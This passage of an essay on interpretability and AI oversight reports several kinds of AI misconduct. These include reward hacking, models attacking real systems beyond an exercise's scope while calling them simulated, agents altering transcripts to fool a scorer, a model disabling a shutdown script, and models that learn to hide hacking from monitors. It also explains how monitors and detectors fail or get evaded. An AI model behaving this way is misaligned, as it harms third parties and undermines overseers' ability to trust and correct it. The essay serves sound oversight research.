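That account is plausible, but the transcript doesn't show that the grader representation caused the model to write the variable. An overseer could test this by suppressing the representation and checking whether the model still wrote the variable. The researchers did run a follow-up experiment in which they edited "rewarded" to "penalised", but it used Opus 4.6 and a different task. The transcript also doesn't show whether the model sought a high grade for its own sake or as a means to something else. A single transcript is good evidence that a model sometimes represents misleading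 its grader, but weak evidence that it generally optimises for high grades.

The developer could still use the finding to look for other tasks that reward false claims of compliance, even before establishing what the model was ultimately optimising for.

### Probes for reward hacking

An NLA can't check every transcript for cases like this. When Anthropic searched for security incidents in 2026, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. Using an NLA to describe just one activation from each would have produced roughly 240 billion tokens. A linear probe needs far less compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. It performs only a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for a large language model reading the same transcript.

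*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the developers wanted. Goodfire tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples include copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently. They also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which aren't cheating in themselves, so the rates may partly reflect a broad definition.

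To find a direction for reward hacking, the researchers wrote simple artificial code examples and calculated the difference in average activations between groups of them. They looked for internet text that strongly activated this direction. One passage described computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in general. Another described a system that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in the maps that it would need later. Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to capture a more general idea of gaming a measure.

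The same evidence suggests that the probe could raise false alarms. Both passages are about cheating, but a model reading them isn't cheating, so a model asked to write a cheat detector might trigger the probe. The title also claims that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but a direction that accompanies the behaviour isn't enough to show this. The model might represent only what cheating is, whereas the title's claim requires it to represent that its own answer would count as cheating.

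Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that language models missed when monitoring the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. This makes them promising for use during training, when a developer could respond to a hack by pausing the run or repairing a task that can't be completed honestly.

How well the probes would work elsewhere depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If 70% of runs involve hacking, as might happen in a badly designed training environment, about 98% of its alarms will be correct. If only 1% do, as might be the case in ordinary use, about 85% of its alarms will be false.

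### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were asked to attack a fictional company and retrieve a piece of secret data. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that one of its fictional targets regularly installed a Python package whose name no one had registered on PyPI, the public repository for such packages. The model spent most of the exercise finding a way to register an account, then published malicious code under the package's name. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

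Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic first reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

The belief matters because the same actions could have come from a system with a harmless aim and a mistaken view of its surroundings, or from one that knew or suspected its targets were real and carried on anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann described much the same ambiguity. Here, the model's beliefs are what an observer can't see.

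Anthropic's strongest evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise signs that the systems were real, but something about the long task made it explain them away.

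The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the malicious package. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the model attacked in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. Doubt alone evidently didn't stop the model, which counts against an honest mistake as the whole explanation. But the model did change its plan when told plainly that the host was live, so it wasn't simply indifferent to real targets either.

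Anthropic then looked for unspoken doubts in the activations. One tool, the template lens (T-lens), measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in matched text. This is consistent with some hidden uncertainty, but the difference is small.

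The NLA gave a more direct signal. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA texts indicated that the environment was real. For example, when the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, the NLA text described a real Stripe page (Stripe is a payment company). Anthropic excluded cases where the model's own nearby text questioned whether the environment was real. But "a real Stripe page" could also mean that the page had loaded without an error. The 19% would be more informative alongside the rate for runs that were actually simulated.

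The researchers also interrupted the transcript at various points to ask Mythos 5 whether it was doing any harm. In 2,430 answers, it said its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of these (4%), the NLA output repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted if it had at least ten tokens with such mentions in at least three of five NLA runs. Anthropic notes that this may be benign, because the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing and the NLA may only have been describing the text.

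An internal research model in another of the incidents allowed a better comparison. When asked what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it wouldn't proceed. In 210 of those, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Ten of the 210 had a stable sign of rationalisation, while Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If the comparison used only the 15 remaining answers, it is weak evidence of a difference, because with a true rate of 10 in 210 there would be roughly an even chance of finding none in 15.

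Anthropic calls these internal readings inconclusive by themselves and only weak evidence that the models' statements didn't reflect their internal states. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is a little awkward, since the model's written reasoning was what was in doubt. But the internal readings are consistent with the behavioural experiments. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers called its answer a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

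Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 had goals beyond the assigned task. Part of the problem may have been that the model tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Describing the model's objective as "complete the exercise" would be roughly right, but would leave out how easily its own recent actions outweighed an instruction about whom it could attack.

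### Investigations without internal readings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate case involving Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the model internet access for a security test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

The institute's researchers studied the case mainly through the model's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation, analysed the model's reasoning and questioned it about the limits of its task. They found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

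Anthropic found much the same gap between statements and actions without reading any activations. So far, interpretability has supplemented these investigations but has not supplied their main conclusions. Internal readings have the potential advantage of not depending on the model's honesty, which matters more when the written record is unreliable.

A third incident in July 2026 shows how this can happen. A large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security benchmark and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the reports on it by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. But the agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful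 alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed.

METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either report. Someone at OpenAI may still have examined the activations, and internal readings might not have explained the attack. But an investigator who wants to try this method needs the model and the inputs it received, so a developer has to preserve both before anyone knows which questions will matter.

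### Monitors in daily use

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But when Anthropic ran similar new monitors on its three main incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Written reasoning can also leave things out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

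An overseer who monitors a model's written reasoning faces two separate problems. The model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves the monitor less to check. It may also argue itself into a false belief, producing plenty of written reasoning that is all misleading. Reading the model's activations might help with both problems, but only if the monitor can recognise the relevant concept.

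OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. This order is sensible because a probe takes little compute, so it can run on far more activity than an investigative agent can. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has also discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

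Google DeepMind's interpretability team has chosen to judge its methods by their performance on measurable tasks connected to safety. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave as one reason that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning. The 2026 incidents closely match those conditions.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that developers also need to catch misbehaviour as it happens. He argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

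The Mythos 5 readings suggest that such a monitor would be hard to rely on by itself. If it blocked an agent whenever an NLA text contradicted the agent's written reasoning, it would have had 44 chances to stop the attack, but it might also stop many harmless agents because the NLA had invented a detail. By contrast, Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an agent's actions, reliably caught the behaviours in these incidents. The classifiers it uses to block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents. Neither method depends on knowing whether Mythos 5 believed its targets were real.

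## What an overseer can conclude from a finding

A tool for reading a model's objective will miss some bad objectives and raise some false alarms, so an overseer has to work out how much its output changes the odds that a model's objective is bad. In a made-up example, 100 of 10,000 models (1%) have a bad objective, and the tool raises an alarm for 80% of those 100 and 5% of the rest. The calculation works the same way with real numbers.

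| | Bad objective | No bad objective | Share with a bad objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |

After an alarm, the chance that a model has a bad objective rises from 1% to about 14%. Most alarms are still false, because good models greatly outnumber bad ones. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to 0.2%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If $B$ means that the model has a bad objective and $A$ means that the tool raises an alarm, then

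$$\frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(\text{not } B \mid A)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A \mid \text{not } B)}.$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of a bad objective by 0.80/0.05 = 16. Silence multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

Now suppose the tool detects a particular kind of bad objective only 5% of the time. It then flags models with that objective as often as good models, so the chance that a model is bad stays at 1% when there is no alarm. An overseer will usually face a mixture of bad objectives. If the tool detects the objectives of half of the 100 bad models 80% of the time and those of the other half 5% of the time, the absence of an alarm lowers the overall chance only to 0.6%. About five in six of the bad models the tool misses have the objective that is harder to detect.

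The detection rate is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because success with planted objectives may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident.

A second tool can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first tool's. If it also has the same error rates and both tools raise an alarm, the chance of a bad objective rises to 72%. But two probes that both respond to any text about cheating will tend to raise the same false alarms, so the second will add little.

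### Detecting a bad objective and certifying a good one

An overseer needs only one finding that holds up when checked to show that a model has a bad objective, but certifying that it has none requires ruling out every bad objective, including those nobody has thought of.

A tool can be very good for confirming that a model has a bad objective and almost useless for ruling one out. Suppose 1% of models have bad objectives, and a tool detects only 10% of them but raises a false alarm for just one good model in 10,000. An alarm would mean a 91% chance of a bad objective, but the absence of an alarm would lower the chance only from 1% to 0.9%. To lower it to 0.01%, a tool could miss no more than about 1% of bad objectives, even if it never raised a false alarm. By comparison, agents with an NLA but no training data missed the planted objective in most runs of the auditing game.

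Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that inspects the 1,000 SAE features most closely related to malice, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But the team wouldn't have looked at features with harmless labels, which could still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much of the model they examined. For example, a team might report that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the highest estimated influence. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the model has no such circuit.

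Even a careful explanation of a very small network, far simpler than a commercial language model, can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how such networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock. Another team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one.

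Finding a good objective in a model is not enough to certify it, because the model may have other objectives too. The maze-solving mouse that sought cheese also tended to head for the top right corner. An overseer who concluded that its goal was cheese would have been right, but would not have expected it to walk past the cheese.

Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that proving the absence of deception looks incredibly hard because networks seem to have some clean structure and a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part but wasn't sure, and he didn't know whether an overseer would need to understand 90% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned.

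### What to do with a finding

The evidence an overseer needs depends on what they plan to do with it. Suppose releasing a model with a bad objective would do 20 times as much damage as a delay. Delaying is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad objective exceeds 5%, so a 14% chance justifies a delay even though the model probably doesn't have a bad objective.

| Use of the finding | What the evidence should show | Cost of being wrong |
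|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | Something specific enough to test | Researchers' time |
| Watch for the concept | It accompanies bad behaviour and rarely appears otherwise | Needless interruptions |
| Correct the training data | Examples in the data that teach or reward the behaviour | Wasted effort, or a hidden problem left in place |
| Withhold release | A risk large enough to justify the delay, in a form decision-makers accept | Lost income and benefits to users |

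Further investigation can weaken the case against a model as well as strengthen it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the task and allow the shutdown. When they made it clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

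Correcting the training data doesn't require a very reliable reading, because the developer can check the data directly. Researchers did this after finding a clue in an NLA's output to why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian.

Withholding a model from release requires stronger evidence, because the overseer usually has to convince other people. Redwood Research imagines a reliable tool that predicts an action will have terrible consequences that humans can't understand even when explained. Redwood doubts this would persuade a company to take costly action, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support. It has the same doubt about a deception probe that responds more strongly when researchers give the model a fake opportunity to escape.

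A reading can still lead the overseer to an input on which the model does something plainly bad. Redwood warns against searching too hard, since with enough effort it may be possible to make any model look misaligned. If a model has already sabotaged research, a reading could also help show whether it did so deliberately.

Redwood also suggests that developers could commit in advance to act on a particular result. This could be a contract, which would in effect be a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. The advantage is that both sides would have to agree on the standard of evidence before anyone knew which side it would favour.

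### Training against a detector

A developer could also train a model against a detector, penalising the model whenever the detector flags it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) explains why this could make the detector worthless. Suppose 90% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a misaligned one. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A slight change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

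Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, 100 of them aligned, and tests them only after training. If 90 of the aligned models and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains every model to pass the test, nearly all of them will, and the chance probably falls to 10%, the same as for an untested model. This is because training favours any change that helps a model pass, whether it removes the bad objective or only makes it harder to detect.

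MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the question and the prize, so the first person to read it looks up the answer.

It is therefore safer to keep the detector for testing finished models and discard those that fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends much the same approach in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares interpretability to a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training so that they can measure performance fairly. He adds that developers shouldn't consult it too often while training a model, because each time they change the training in response, the test becomes a slightly less independent check on the model.

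Testing finished models is expensive, though. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need five or six complete training runs on average to get one that does. His calculation also assumes that some of the developer's ideas work. If none do, each misaligned model still has a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts is 88%. MacDermott accepts that testing achieves little when aligned models are very rare or the detector is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

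*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that developers can't keep every measure of alignment out of training, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough ones. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful kept out of it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith still distinguishes training against a detector from using it to select finished models, but treats the difference as a matter of degree. He says both can favour models that hide their goals, but training against the detector is much more likely to do so, and faster.

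Some experimental evidence points to this danger. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a language model on coding tasks. A second model monitored the first model's written reasoning for reward hacking, such as making tests pass without writing a working program, and the researchers penalised the hacking it detected. The first model learned to keep hacking without making this obvious in its reasoning.

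AuditBench (2026) provides similar evidence. Training its models not to confess left their planted behaviours in place but made the models much less likely to admit to them.

In both experiments, training rewarded the bad behaviour or left it alone, while a separate penalty applied to revealing it. This may explain why the penalty mostly affected what the model revealed. But the review also cites research by the organisation FAR.AI, which found that training against lie detectors could produce either honesty or evasion. The review concludes, from only a few results, that training against a detector may be safe if the measures of good behaviour are strong and varied enough.

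Nanda argues for more research on using internals in training. He points out that all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that developers already reward good-looking outputs. Internals might help them reward something that outputs can't show, such as doing the right thing when the model doesn't think anyone is watching. The standard objection, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2022, is that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Nanda replies that how much this happens, and with which methods, is an empirical question.

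A compromise is to train against some detectors and keep others out of training. This works only if a model that learns to evade the first group doesn't also evade the second. Researchers could test this on models with planted behaviours by training against one detector, then checking how much of the behaviour remains and whether the other detectors still find it.

### Judging a known objective

Suppose an overseer has correctly identified a model's objective, which is to have as few open bug reports as possible. If the model can only edit code, it will fix bugs. If it can also manage the list of reports, it may close them without fixing anything. If it can write to customers, it may persuade them not to report problems. The objective is the same in all three cases, but the model has different options. An overseer who approved the objective after watching the model edit code would have judged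 it correctly for that setting only.

Interpretability alone can't provide the standard for this judgement. Barez and colleagues note that an overseer who knows how a model refuses a request can check and alter the refusal, but can't learn from this which requests the model should refuse. The overseer also has to predict the consequences of an objective. This is easy for "reach the yellow gem" and much harder for "make people's lives go well", even if everyone agrees on what the words mean.

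Carlsmith thinks part of this problem is manageable. He proposes giving models the objective of following instructions, which leaves humans to write instructions that rule out harm. Most reasonable instructions plainly forbid sabotage or taking over the world, and other AI systems can help search for loopholes. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he adds that a model with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely where it matters. So an overseer may not need to find an objective that a good person would have.

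Carlsmith worries more about whether the objective will keep producing safe behaviour when the model gains dangerous new options. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes", because an overseer can't safely test a model by giving it a real chance to seize power.

To show when such a prediction can be reliable, he imagines a model that has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Its developers have trained it not to press a button that would give it extra computing power, which would help with most tasks. They can leave fans of several other teams out of the training, check that the model doesn't press the button when it first meets them, and reasonably expect the same with Dolphins fans. A model that gains the power to escape human control faces a much bigger change, and safe tests may not capture what matters about that change. The prediction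 is harder still if the model becomes more capable at the same time.

A cautious overseer could refuse to run any system whose objective they can't evaluate. They would reject some good systems, but they wouldn't have to predict every consequence of an unfamiliar goal. They would still need a reliable reading of the objectives they did allow.

### How far to rely on interpretability

Amodei's long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high chance of revealing many kinds of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without better interpretability.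 The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that policymakers will face difficult choices if such systems arrive before interpretability is ready.

Nanda used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. By 2025 he no longer expected current research to provide them for superintelligent systems, using interpretability or any other method. He made an exception for research done by very capable AI systems, because he didn't feel able to predict its effects. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He thought people had noticed the flaws in behavioural tests but hadn't scrutinised interpretability in the same way. He still wanted interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because even a weak signal is useful if its errors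 differ from those of the other layers.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A tool could detect most problems in the models of 2027 and still fall far short of 99.9% against a superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore partly about the standard of proof and partly about two factual questions, how quickly the methods will improve and whether they will keep working on more capable models. Barez and colleagues are closer to Nanda, and describe interpretability as one part of a safety strategy rather than a guarantee.

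*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* judges a method by a more immediate standard, whether it helps with a measurable task related to safety. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but later decided that this had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It also predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was largely false. By contrast, simple steering in a real audit raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%.

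One commenter objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that much of the field had given up on solving alignment. Another replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements. The team agreed that some researchers should keep doing basic science, but thought too many were already drawn to it. A better estimate of today's error rates wouldn't settle this disagreement about how research succeeds.

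Marks expects ordinary training to fix a bad behaviour at least as well as interpretability could if developers can produce the behaviour and recognise it. He thinks interpretability is more promising when they can't obtain the right examples or can't tell whether an answer is good. He doesn't value an explanation for its own sake, and points out that most people would choose an AI doctor that is right 99% of the time over one that is fully interpretable but right 95% of the time. By this standard, a method that fails to improve an ordinary classifier might still be worth having when a model represents internally that it is cheating but doesn't disclose it.

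Carlsmith agrees that internals matter most when an overseer can't judge the output. He doubts, for example, that a large team of average crowdworkers could learn to evaluate research in string theory. An overseer in that position has to judge the process that produced the work. Carlsmith also distinguishes reading a model's motivations from writing them, which means setting them directly. An overseer might discover that a model is scheming and have no way to make it stop. The reading would still help the overseer compare training methods, provided that the overseer didn't spoil it by training the model against it.

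Carlsmith is optimistic about behavioural research, because researchers can test an AI system in far more situations than they could test a person. But a schemer would try to behave like a safe model in all of them. He fears that moderate success at interpretability could still leave some schemers undetected, and he warns that advanced systems may think in concepts that humans can't understand. But he expects AI labour to speed up interpretability research, since researchers can often check the results by experiment.

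Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, but Redwood doubts that evidence from a model's internals alone would trigger a strong response. The record so far favours Redwood's view, since internal readings played only a supporting part in the investigations of Claude Mythos 5.

### What outside auditors would need

An outside auditor who can only talk to a model may discover that a safeguard fails without learning which part of the model is responsible or how to repair it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions that works because the user threatens to delete the model.

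To infer a model's objective from its concepts, an auditor needs to read the model's activations on inputs the auditor chooses, and to change those activations while the model runs. This doesn't necessarily require a copy of the weights, since the developer could run the auditor's experiments on its own computers. The auditor should also have access to the training data, which seemed to matter more than access to the model's internals in the original auditing game.

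The auditor also needs to know how the developer has already used its detectors. A clean result means much less if the developer trained the model against the same detector, or tried 20 versions and submitted the one that passed. The developer should disclose which detectors influenced training and how many models it rejected. The auditor could also keep some detectors secret so that the developer can't train against them or use them to choose which model to submit.

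In 2025 Amodei thought it was too early for the law to require scans of models' internals, because it wasn't clear what such a law should ask for. He preferred to make developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. Illinois has since become the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors don't need to examine a model's activations to establish whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. But if legislators want auditors to assess what a model is optimising for, they will have to give them the means to run experiments on the model and access to its training history.
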